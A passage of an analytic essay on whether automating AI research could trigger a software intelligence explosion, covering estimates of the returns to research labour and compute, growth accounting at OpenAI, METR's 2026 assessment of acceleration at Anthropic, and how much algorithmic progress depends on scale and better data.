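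Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They start from evidence on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research input. They raise the figure because better software makes AI researchers more capable as well as cheaper to run, and lower it because experiment compute would no longer be growing. Several of these adjustments are as large as the final estimate, so the evidence doesn't establish whether r is above or below 1.

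In this model of software progress, extra compute multiplies the pace at every level of software by the same factor. A company that starts off twice as fast therefore goes through the same sequence of improvements in half the time, and its peak pace is twice as high. The extra compute doesn't change how far software can improve before progress slows down. In practice the company may gain less, because its researchers don't benefit from most improvements until it has trained a new AI model, which takes time.

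If compute keeps growing, the effect on the pace of progress lasts even when r is below 1. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* assumes that training and inference compute grow at a constant rate after automation. The AI workforce then grows along with compute, faster than a company can hire people. The feedback from better software multiplies the pace by a further 1/(1 − r), which is 2 when r is 0.5 and 5 when r is 0.8. With Davidson's quick best guesses for the inputs, automation makes software progress 3.3 times as fast, and overall AI progress 2.1 times as fast if software accounts for half of it. Unlike the jump in the table, this faster pace lasts as long as compute keeps growing at that rate.

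### What a tenfold gain in effective compute is worth

Whether faster progress sustains itself depends on how much better AI researchers become as software improves. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, also by Greenblatt, tries to estimate how capability grows with effective compute. He guesses that once AI systems match top human experts, each tenfold gain in effective compute lets a company run 3 times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and also more capable.

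Greenblatt measures the gain in capability in two ways. One is a 20-fold improvement in rank within a profession, such as a move from 1,000th best to 50th best. The other is about 1.2 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the distance from a profession's median to roughly its 84th percentile. He thinks rank may work better near the top of the human range but understates progress beyond that range. In the board game Go, for example, he expects the best program anyone could now build would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

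The evidence for this exchange rate is thin. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5 and scored 0.5 to 1.9 standard deviations higher, depending on the exam. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved by about one standard deviation in competitive programming and a mathematics contest, with roughly ten times the compute at each step. Comparisons with human brain size and with AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go, suggest larger gains of 2 to 6 standard deviations. None of these comparisons measures research ability, and Greenblatt describes the error bars as huge.

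The gains add up quickly if the rate holds. Greenblatt imagines a company that starts with the equivalent of 20,000 AI researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a person and about as good as the tenth-best human in the field. After a millionfold gain in effective compute, the company would have 20 million, each working 200 times as fast as a person and about six standard deviations better than the best human. He warns that such an advantage may be worth little in some fields, and that returns to ability could diminish sharply just beyond the human range, where nobody has data.

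He also suggests extrapolating from how quickly AI systems cross the human range, which raises the baseline problem again. Suppose AI systems take one calendar year to go from the level of a company's median researcher to the level of its best few, and AI help makes overall progress three times as fast during that year. The gap then represents three years of progress at the old rate. If full automation brings another five years of progress at the old rate, AI systems will improve by about 1.7 more gaps. Someone who ignored the acceleration would treat the gap as one year of progress and predict five more gaps.

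One can use Greenblatt's figures to estimate how much a tenfold gain in effective compute would speed up research. With an exponent of 0.5 on labour and a p of 0.5, running three times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed makes research about 1.5 times as fast. For the effect of higher quality, one can use a survey figure cited by Forethought, a sixfold gain from replacing median researchers with the best ones. Greenblatt puts the gap between median and best at about three standard deviations, which at his exchange rate takes two and a half tenfold gains in effective compute to cross. One tenfold gain therefore multiplies the pace by 6^0.4, or about 2. Together with the extra copies and speed, this makes research about 3 times as fast.

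If that gain came entirely from better software, A would have grown tenfold, and at a β of 0.5 the growing difficulty would slow progress by a factor of 3.2. The two effects almost cancel, giving an r just below 1. A small change in the guesses would shift this balance. For example, if a company of top researchers were only three times as fast as one of median researchers, the gain would fall to about 2.3 and r to about 0.7.

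## How are the returns to compute and to labour measured in AI companies?

No AI company has published an experiment that varies compute and research labour separately, so economists estimate the returns from growth rates, budgets and staff surveys. The data they usually use imply that doubling both inputs eventually makes algorithms about twice as efficient. Labour's share of that return is far less certain, and the estimate changes about threefold depending on which of a company's chips are counted as research compute.

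### Two inputs that grew together

AI companies have added chips and staff at the same time, so it is hard to tell which produced the progress. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated the growth rates for OpenAI in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI. From late 2022, the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language-model software became about three times as efficient each year. The corresponding continuous growth rates (the natural logarithms of those factors) are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1.

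If the pace of software progress is steady, the law of motion requires that

a × growth of L + b × growth of E = β × growth of A

where a and b are the elasticities of the pace with respect to labour and experiment compute. History supplies the three growth rates, but a, b and β are all unknown. With β at 1, elasticities of 0.2 for labour and 0.72 for compute fit the OpenAI figures. So do 0.8 for labour and 0.32 for compute. Years in which only one input jumped would help to choose between them, but Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for software, not a figure for each year.

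*Economic Impacts of AI-Augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) estimated how researchers and computing produced new ideas in two computer-vision tasks. It found this work notably more capital-intensive than traditional research, which suggests a fairly large b. But the study predates the current race to build language models, and its numbers may not apply to companies with thousands of times as much compute.

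### Growth accounting

Growth accounting gets around the problem by combining the two inputs first and estimating a single return to both. Rearranging the condition for a steady pace gives

return to research = growth of A / growth of R = λ/β

A return of 1 means that doubling research effort R eventually doubles A. To calculate the growth of R, Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of research spending, S:

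growth of R = S_L × growth of L + S_E × growth of E + S_K × growth of K

Ho and Whitfill's calculation leaves out inference compute K, which was a minor input in those years. They put compute's share at 0.67, so research effort grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives a return of 0.96. Had they counted only staff, research effort would have grown at 0.85 and the return would have been 1.3. Counting only staff attributes to researchers progress that extra chips helped to produce.

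The return of 0.96 is for expanding staff and chips together. In the Cobb–Douglas case, the return to labour alone is this figure multiplied by labour's share, 0.33 × 0.96, or about 0.32. Ten times the labour with the same chips would therefore raise A by a factor of about 2 in the long run, whereas the staff-only calculation implies a factor of about 20.

Cunningham and colleagues get almost the same overall return from a simpler calculation. They assume that staff, experiment compute and algorithmic efficiency all triple every year, which makes the return exactly 1. The spending shares don't affect this result, because a weighted average of equal growth rates is the same whatever the weights. That is useful because nobody outside the companies knows the shares well, but the calculation therefore gives no information about labour and compute separately.

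The growth of A is the weakest part of the estimate. Estimates of it in the studies that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining at small scale, to tenfold a year, for the whole process of developing a model. Combined with Ho and Whitfill's figures for the inputs, these estimates imply a return between 0.35 and 2.

The inputs are uncertain too. OpenAI's researchers use ideas from universities and other companies, and research effort in universities has probably grown more slowly than at OpenAI. Including university research effort would lower the growth of R and raise the return. But methods invented elsewhere may be less useful if they fail at the scale of frontier training runs. Ho and Whitfill also used the number of published papers as the input, and got central estimates above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, all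 with very wide ranges. Giving compute two thirds of the weight would divide those estimates by three and put them all below 1.

The method also assumes that progress is steady. If progress is speeding up, some of the growth in research effort is producing the acceleration, so the simple ratio understates λ/β. This assumption was tolerable for 2022 to 2025, but the evidence from Anthropic described below suggests it may no longer hold.

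### Why budgets contain information about elasticities

Growth accounting should weight inputs by their elasticities, and spending shares can substitute for these only if companies spend their money well. On OpenAI's 2024 figures of $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, 1% more staff would have cost $7 million and 1% more compute $10 million. If a dollar bought more research when spent on compute than on salaries, the company could have done more research on the same budget by shifting money from staff to compute. A company that spends well would keep shifting money until an extra dollar bought the same amount of research either way. At that point, 1% more compute must add 10/7 as much research effort as 1% more staff.

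One can define research effort, R, so that doubling both compute and labour doubles it. The two elasticities then add up to 1 and equal each input's share of spending, 0.59 for compute and 0.41 for labour. Ho and Whitfill get about 0.75 for compute when they count only research staff, include pay in equity and use a broader measure of research spending. Their estimate of 0.67 for compute is the average of 0.59 and 0.75.

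If a company misjudges the value of chips, its spending shares will be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues note that the shares still reveal what the company believes about its marginal returns, which is somewhat informative when managers see the results of their own experiments. However, managers may have formed those beliefs long before the spending appears in the accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Part of its 2026 compute budget therefore reflects decisions made in early 2025, when AI systems were much less useful as researchers.

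The price of a chip in the accounts may also be too low. According to Anthropic's filing, all workloads share the same pool of compute, and customers want more of it than the company has. If Anthropic could sell another hour of chip time for more than it pays, the real cost of using that hour for research is the revenue from the lost sale. Valuing research chips at this higher cost would raise compute's share and its implied elasticity. By contrast, counting equity pay at today's share prices makes labour look more expensive, though researchers may have accepted it when it was worth far less.

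Even perfect accounts would describe only the current mix of inputs. If labour and compute are complements and AI systems make labour abundant, labour's elasticity will fall, and labour's share in the old accounts will overstate it. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this effect from changes in relative prices, but their results, described above, were inconclusive.

### How companies divide their compute

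Calculating compute's share requires deciding which compute counts as research. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI used its compute in 2024, mainly from documents the company had shared with investors. The documents list $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving customers and $1 billion for research. OpenAI was spreading its research costs over several years, so Epoch AI assumed a two-year period and doubled the research figure to $2 billion. It then combined research and training into $5 billion of "R&D compute", because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes the two.

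Epoch AI next estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced over about a year. It assumed that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives roughly $400 million, out of about $500 million for all the models. These final runs used 10 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

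Not all of that is compute for testing ideas, but most of it is probably closer to E than to T. Adding it to research spending greatly changes labour's share. The table uses Ho and Whitfill's growth rates and keeps salaries at $700 million.

| Research compute counted, 2024 | Compute's share | Return to research | Labour's part of the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (as listed in OpenAI's documents) | 59% | 0.99 | 0.41 |
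| $2 billion (allowing for spread costs) | 74% | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| $4.5 billion (all R&D compute except final runs) | 87% | 0.89 | 0.12 |

The overall return hardly changes, because staff and compute grew at fairly similar rates. Labour's part of that return falls by more than two thirds, but it would be higher if equity were included. If total pay for research were three times the salary bill, labour's share in the last row would be about 32 per cent, close to the figure Ho and Whitfill used.

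Epoch AI's division of compute also affects estimates of how many near-frontier experiments a company can run. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was a third of training compute, which is enough for about 33 experiments at 1 per cent of the scale of the training runs. If experiments used nine times as much compute as final runs, the company could run about 900, and it would be much less clear that it was short of them.

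Two Chinese companies have since disclosed enough to test whether OpenAI's small share of spending on final runs was unusual. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used documents from the stock-market listings of MiniMax and Z.ai. They estimated that final runs accounted for 22.6 per cent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 per cent at OpenAI. MiniMax's higher share fits the expectation that companies behind the frontier spend less on exploration because they can copy what works. Z.ai's share doesn't fit, because it is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

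These are shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during research, when engineers are fixing failed jobs or waiting between runs, so experiments account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending. Spending is the right measure for growth accounting, as long as compute costs the same for both uses.

More recent figures are less detailed. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending for 2025 at $9 billion. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute of all kinds that year, about three times as much as in 2024. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Its estimate for the first half of 2025 is at least $1.2 billion. None of these sources gives the breakdown that matters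 here, between spending on final training runs, experiments and AI researchers.

OpenAI said that coding inference's share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months, but this is a poor measure of growth in research effort. Suppose the share rose from 0.2 to 20 per cent while total research compute stayed the same. Experiments would have lost about a fifth of their chips. If OpenAI was dividing its compute well throughout, the last chip was worth the same in either use, so moving chips from one to the other would not count as growth in research effort. The gain came from whatever made the move worthwhile, presumably better models that did more work per chip. Growth accounting captures this only if it measures AI labour by the work done instead of the compute used. Cunningham and colleagues suggest dividing total research spending by an index of input prices, but they know of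 no suitable index. It would have to include the price of a unit of AI research work, which nobody publishes.

### What staff report about AI assistance

AI assistance offers another way to estimate the return to labour, because it increases labour much faster than hiring does. If AI assistance multiplies research labour by U and the pace of software progress by m, the average elasticity of that pace with respect to labour is ln m / ln U. Both U and m are hard to measure.

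Most evidence about U comes from asking people. Cunningham and colleagues cite a May 2026 METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks, put the figure at about 4 times for the company's own staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that by October, Anthropic employees were reporting about 12 times in informal Slack polls, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

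These groups used different models and did different jobs, so the figures don't necessarily conflict. But people are poor judges of their own speed. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence. It criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. It considered the October polls very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and making one person faster does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

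Counts of code don't rely on self-reports, but they measure research less directly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that engineers merged about 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By the third quarter, the increase was 45-fold, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

Kwa has tried to infer researchers' uplift from this kind of data. If engineers spent half their time coding, and each project needed a fixed amount of code and of other work, even instant coding could at most double their output of code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that engineers can replace some of the other work with code, for example by building and testing an idea instead of debating it. It could also mean that much of the extra code is worth little. One reader described testing more product ideas than before at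 lower cost, but finding good ones about as often.

An engineer's output may grow much less than the amount of code they write. If coding and other work combine in a Cobb–Douglas function with equal weights, an engineer who writes 8 times as much code and does the same amount of other work produces 2.8 times the output, and one who writes 45 times as much code produces 6.7 times the output. These figures are probably too high, because they assume that the average line of code is as useful as before.

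### The acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence about the effect on progress is an assessment of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November 2026, after 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and included results from unreleased models. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other sources of error, METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but described that share as very uncertain.

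Anthropic's recent system cards give lower figures than METR's estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, cites at least 1.5 times from the card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and about 1.7 times from the later card for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher mainly because it includes newer unreleased models. One could still argue from public models alone that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same.

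METR's figure is for overall capability, so we have to convert it into software progress before comparing it with labour uplift. If 80 per cent of the acceleration comes from AI, AI help alone made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast as in the earlier period. If software accounts for two thirds of progress, as Greenblatt estimates, software progress would have to be about 2.1 times as fast. The table gives the elasticity with respect to labour for different values of the uplift and of METR's acceleration.

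| Labour uplift | If progress is 1.3 times as fast | If 1.9 times | If 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 1.06 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

An uplift of 4 and the central estimate give an elasticity of 0.53, very close to Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55. An uplift of 12 gives about half that. But people who report being 12 times as productive may mean that they get as much done as a team of 12 would. With a parallelisation penalty of 0.5, that is equivalent to working about 3.5 times as fast, and the elasticity is about 0.59. A 45-fold increase in code, a 12-fold increase in reported productivity and a doubling of progress can therefore all be true at once. They don't determine the elasticity, because the estimate depends mostly on how one interprets the polls.

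Another problem is that the 12-fold figure describes the best internal model in October, whereas the acceleration is an average over the previous year, when employees had weaker models. An elasticity calculated from these two figures will therefore be too small. Researchers also already had some AI help in the earlier period, so METR's ratio isn't strictly a progress multiplier.

Faster growth in experiment compute may explain part of the acceleration. METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, but experiment compute could have. Anthropic's total compute spending tripled in 2025, and its spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. If experiment compute had been tripling every year and then grew fivefold, it would be 1.7 times as large as on the old trend. With an elasticity of 0.45, software progress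 would then be about 1.26 times as fast, and overall progress about 17 per cent faster. This roughly matches the fifth of the acceleration that METR does not attribute to AI, but the match could easily be a coincidence, since the spending figures mix experiments with training runs and AI labour.

Outsiders cannot check METR's attribution because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying that the evidence could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much," and promised a separate analysis by Anthropic. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid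 slowdown calls* also reports disagreements within METR's team. The index covers well-specified tasks, on which AI progress may be unusually fast. METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

### Experiments that would vary one input at a time

Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much faster progress would be if they had twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The answer about doubling both gives an estimate of λ. If a manager expects progress to be 1.6 times as fast, λ is about 0.68. The answers about doubling only one input show how the return divides between labour and compute, without assuming that the company spends its money well.

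The survey would be much less informative about substitution between compute and labour. With equal weights and no parallelisation penalty, doubling labour alone would make progress 1.41 times as fast if ρ is 0, 1.38 times if ρ is −0.4 and 1.33 times if ρ is −1. No manager can judge the pace of research that precisely. Asking about a tenfold increase would better distinguish these values of ρ, but few managers have experienced an increase that large.

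A company could measure the returns to labour and compute by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe this approach as informative but expensive. The simplest version would have four groups of teams: one with its usual resources, one with ten times the compute, one with ten times the labour, and one with both. If labour and compute are strong complements, teams would gain little from an increase in only one but a great deal from an increase in both. Random assignment matters because companies normally give more chips and staff to projects that already look promising, which makes both inputs seem more productive than they are.

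Such a trial would need many teams, since a few ideas may account for most of the progress and luck could decide which group finds them. Teams would also have to keep their discoveries from the other groups for a while, which would hurt a company in a race. A trial within one company would also miss some of the duplication that happens when every team expands at once.

Ho and Whitfill also proposed randomising researchers' compute budgets and testing experimentally whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. They acknowledged that doing the second test at the frontier takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which only a handful of companies have.

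Using AI agents as the labour would make a trial much cheaper. A company could hold experiment compute fixed and give agents a thousand times as many tokens on some problems as on others. This change in labour would be far larger than hiring could achieve, and closer to the range that matters for full automation. But the results would apply only to the agents in the trial. Current agents often stop making progress on a problem well before people do, so a low return to extra tokens could reflect the agents' limited abilities instead of a shortage of compute. To tell these apart, the company could give some of the stalled agents more experiment compute and assign human researchers to help others.

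## How much software progress depends on larger training runs?

Some of what researchers count as software progress comes from larger training runs. The main study attributes most of the gains in pretraining between 2012 and 2023 to two changes that help large runs much more than small ones, but it extrapolates from very small models. Other experiments suggest that better training data explains much of the progress. The answer matters for the returns to labour because a company whose training compute stopped growing could gain only from improvements that work at its existing scale.

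### Software progress as a residual

Nobody can observe the level of software, A, directly. Researchers usually work out how much more capable models should have become from extra training compute alone, and attribute the rest of the improvement to software. Cunningham and colleagues write the usual assumption as

C = A · T

where C is an index of capability that would rise in proportion to training compute, T, if software never changed. If C rises a hundredfold while T rises tenfold, A must have risen tenfold. Economists measure productivity in a similar way, as the growth in output that growth in labour and capital does not explain.

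The calculation works if a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Suppose instead that a method saves no compute in a small training run but reduces the compute needed tenfold in a run 10,000 times larger. A company that adopts the method and then scales up will appear to make tenfold software progress, even if its researchers discover nothing else. Comparing the compute needed to reach one fixed result, such as GPT-2's loss, avoids this mistake, but the answer then applies only to models of about that size.

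### Small gains everywhere and large gains at scale

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest essay for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) divides innovations into two kinds. Compute-independent innovations help both small and large models. Compute-dependent innovations do little for small models, or make them worse, and are useful only with a lot of compute.

Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers passing through a network within a stable range, is compute-independent. It sped up the much smaller networks of 2016, and developers still use it. Josephson's example of a compute-dependent innovation is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text. Researchers first tested it in 2019, mainly on small models that had memory to spare, so its value became clear only as models grew.

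Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago tested several innovations on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters instead of 1.5 billion. They measured each innovation's compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute a model would need to reach the same loss without it. If a model needs 100 hours of chip time without an innovation and 50 with it, the gain is 2. This measure describes a training method, whereas the compute-equivalent multiplier describes AI help with research.

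Three changes (layer normalisation, a newer way of encoding word order, and a faster way of calculating attention) gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold. Multi-query attention gave no gain in training. For the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, Josephson cites 10- to 50-fold gains at large scale. He estimates that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99 per cent of the total historical gain.

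That share seems too high. Gains multiply, so it is natural to divide them by their logarithms. By that measure, a 50-fold gain accounts for only about 76 per cent of the total when combined with a 3.5-fold gain. The experiments also used only one model size, so they could not show whether any gain grows with scale. Josephson classified the innovations partly from published descriptions of which models used them.

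### From LSTMs to Transformers

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether software progress depends on scale in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an earlier estimate that pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the innovations responsible.

They first took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. Most changes made a difference of less than a factor of two. The modern learning-rate schedule saved less than 5 per cent, for example, while a better optimiser saved about 40 per cent. Multiplying the individual gains, including the gain from switching from LSTMs (an older kind of language model) to Transformers, gave a predicted total of 21.7. The measured total was only 7.9, because some components work well only with others from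 the same period. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, raised the total to about 76, still far below 22,000.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters. In both designs, the part of the loss that training can remove fell as a power of training compute, with an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers. At these rates, halving this part of the loss takes about 31,000 times the compute with an LSTM and about 1,700 times with a Transformer. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale, from 7.9-fold at the higher of two loss levels to 29-fold at the lower one. By contrast, replacing four of the Transformer's newer components with older ones hardly changed the exponent.

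Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable training run in 2023.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other changes, including mixture-of-experts models | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

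The second row shows the gain from correcting published advice on how to use extra training compute. In 2020, researchers recommended spending most of it on larger models, but in 2022 others showed that the amount of training data should grow as fast as model size. The earlier advice becomes less efficient as training runs grow. The study calculated the gain from a formula and assumed that developers had followed the earlier advice, which is uncertain for many models.

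A total gain of 3,360-fold over 11 years is about 2.1-fold a year, compared with about 1.5-fold a year for the small-scale total of 76-fold. Cunningham and colleagues cite the study for annual gains of 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. For runs of 10^16 operations, the total gain may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give in ten years.

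The evidence that the two curves have different slopes is fairly strong within the range the study measured. The size of the gap at the frontier is much less certain, because the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the exponents were up to 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total gain would range from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves' values at 10^16 operations stayed the same. Developers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and a similar effort might have found better ways to scale LSTMs.

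### How much progress to attribute to researchers

Scale dependence can create apparent progress without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, with training compute growing about 4.1-fold a year, its historical rate. The developer's algorithms seem to improve by about 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, but show no improvement when compared with an ordinary Transformer, because they are always twice as efficient as it is.

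This affects the return to research, which Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for OpenAI put at 1.1 / 1.15, or 0.96. A gain of 63 per cent a year is a continuous growth rate of 0.49. If larger training runs produced that much of the growth in A, then

return to research = (1.1 − 0.49) / 1.15 = 0.53

Labour's part of the return would fall from about 0.32 to 0.18, and ten times the labour at fixed compute would eventually raise A 1.5-fold instead of twofold. This correction is probably near the upper end because it treats LSTMs as the reference for software progress throughout. Most of the correction would disappear if the reference were a Transformer.

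The result depends even more on the pace of software progress, which is uncertain. Epoch AI's newsletter essay gives a best guess of tenfold a year once improvements after pretraining are included, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50 times. At tenfold a year, the same calculation gives a return of 1.6 even after the subtraction. According to the essay, existing models of research may greatly overstate what research effort achieves because they leave out training compute.

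### What would happen if training compute stopped growing

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) · T

Here min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms raise capability only while A is below T, because beyond that the company lacks the compute to benefit from them. The table uses invented numbers to compare this formula with the usual one.

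| A | A · T, with T = 100 | min(A, T) · T, with T = 100 | min(A, T) · T, with T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

With T fixed at 100, capability stops rising at T², or 10,000, once A reaches 100. Beyond that point, adding AI researchers has no effect on capability, so the return to research labour is zero. If the company already has an A of 10,000 and raises T from 100 to 1,000, capability rises a hundredfold. Anyone assuming C = A · T would attribute only a tenfold gain to the increase in T and the remaining tenfold to software, although the algorithms had not changed.

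Actual algorithms do not have such a sharp limit. The Transformer already outperformed the LSTM at the smallest scales compared, and modest improvements helped at every scale. But steady progress during a period of rapid scaling is weak evidence about progress without scaling, because both formulas fit a history in which A and T grew together and A never exceeded T.

### Whether researchers found what they were looking for

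Cunningham and colleagues reply to their own example that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected to have them. A company that expects its compute to triple every year has little reason to look for methods that get the most out of today's amount. If compute stopped growing, or if a company asked AI systems to improve themselves with fixed compute, research could shift towards making better use of the existing scale, which economists call "directed technical change". University laboratories, which have little compute, already do some research of this kind.

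The NanoGPT speedrun gives this reply some support. Its contributors made training more than 20 times faster in two years on the same chips, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the speedrun measures time, which includes gains from software that makes the chips work faster, while the study counts operations. Some of the speedrun's improvements may also not help larger models, though Muon has.

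One argument against the reply is that companies have always had good reason to look for gains that do not depend on scale, since a method that halves the cost of every training run is valuable whether or not compute is growing. If they have found few, such gains may be hard to find. Epoch AI makes a similar point about why nobody has yet found innovations that greatly improve performance at fixed compute, but concedes that a very large number of capable AI researchers might find them.

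Scale-dependent algorithms could help researchers even without larger training runs. Today's largest runs are far larger than those of a few years ago, and some algorithms that would work well at this scale may still be undiscovered. Finding one would improve capability without more training compute, though noticing it might take large experiments. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* therefore treats scale dependence as part of a plausible argument either for or against a software intelligence explosion, depending on one's other assumptions.

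### Better data

Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better training data explains most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions, which closely match what benchmarks test. Millidge admits that he is relying on experience in the field instead of detailed evidence, and proposes testing the claim by training old and new model designs on old and new data.

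Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 operations. They compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than loss, because a model's loss depends on its dataset. At the largest budget, newer data gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency and newer designs gave a 3.7-fold gain.

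When Patel and Han updated both together, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, compared with the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would give. They describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent because adding their effects explains 88 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores. But additive effects on scores don't imply that gains in compute efficiency multiply, and the overlap is about as large as the one Gundlach and colleagues found between components.

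The choice of benchmark also affects the results. The Pile, a dataset that includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than an older collection of web pages, probably because the benchmarks consist mainly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Careful filtering may help small models most, since large ones have room to learn from lower-quality text too. Patel and Han also think their method undervalues model design, which may have contributed mainly by stopping very large training runs from breaking down.

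These results and Gundlach's can both be right, because they measure different things. The Transformer had already replaced the LSTM by 2019, so Patel and Han's experiment doesn't cover the largest scale-dependent change, while Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on data. Even if better data accounted for the entire 6.5-fold gap between Gundlach's total and the earlier estimate of 22,000, the two scale-dependent changes would still make up about 72 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI thinks data better explains more recent progress, because models improved considerably in the year before its essay without much growth in training compute.

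When progress comes from data, extra labour can achieve more without extra compute. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could probably have made many past improvements to datasets by testing different selections of text. Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering pretraining data to give a one-time gain, since it selects from a fixed stock, but they think AI systems could help produce the tasks and practice environments used later in training. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

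Some data improvements use labour or compute that the usual accounts omit. Millidge puts the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-written training data, at around $1 billion each. The doctors and scientists who write the examples are not in an AI company's headcount, so calculations based on headcount attribute their work to its researchers. Synthetic data can leave training compute uncounted in the same way. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. It kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute, a gain of more than 30-fold if one ignores the compute used to train BERT. This technique, called distillation, reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but does not by itself produce a model better than the best one available.

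### Whether laboratories with less compute can keep up

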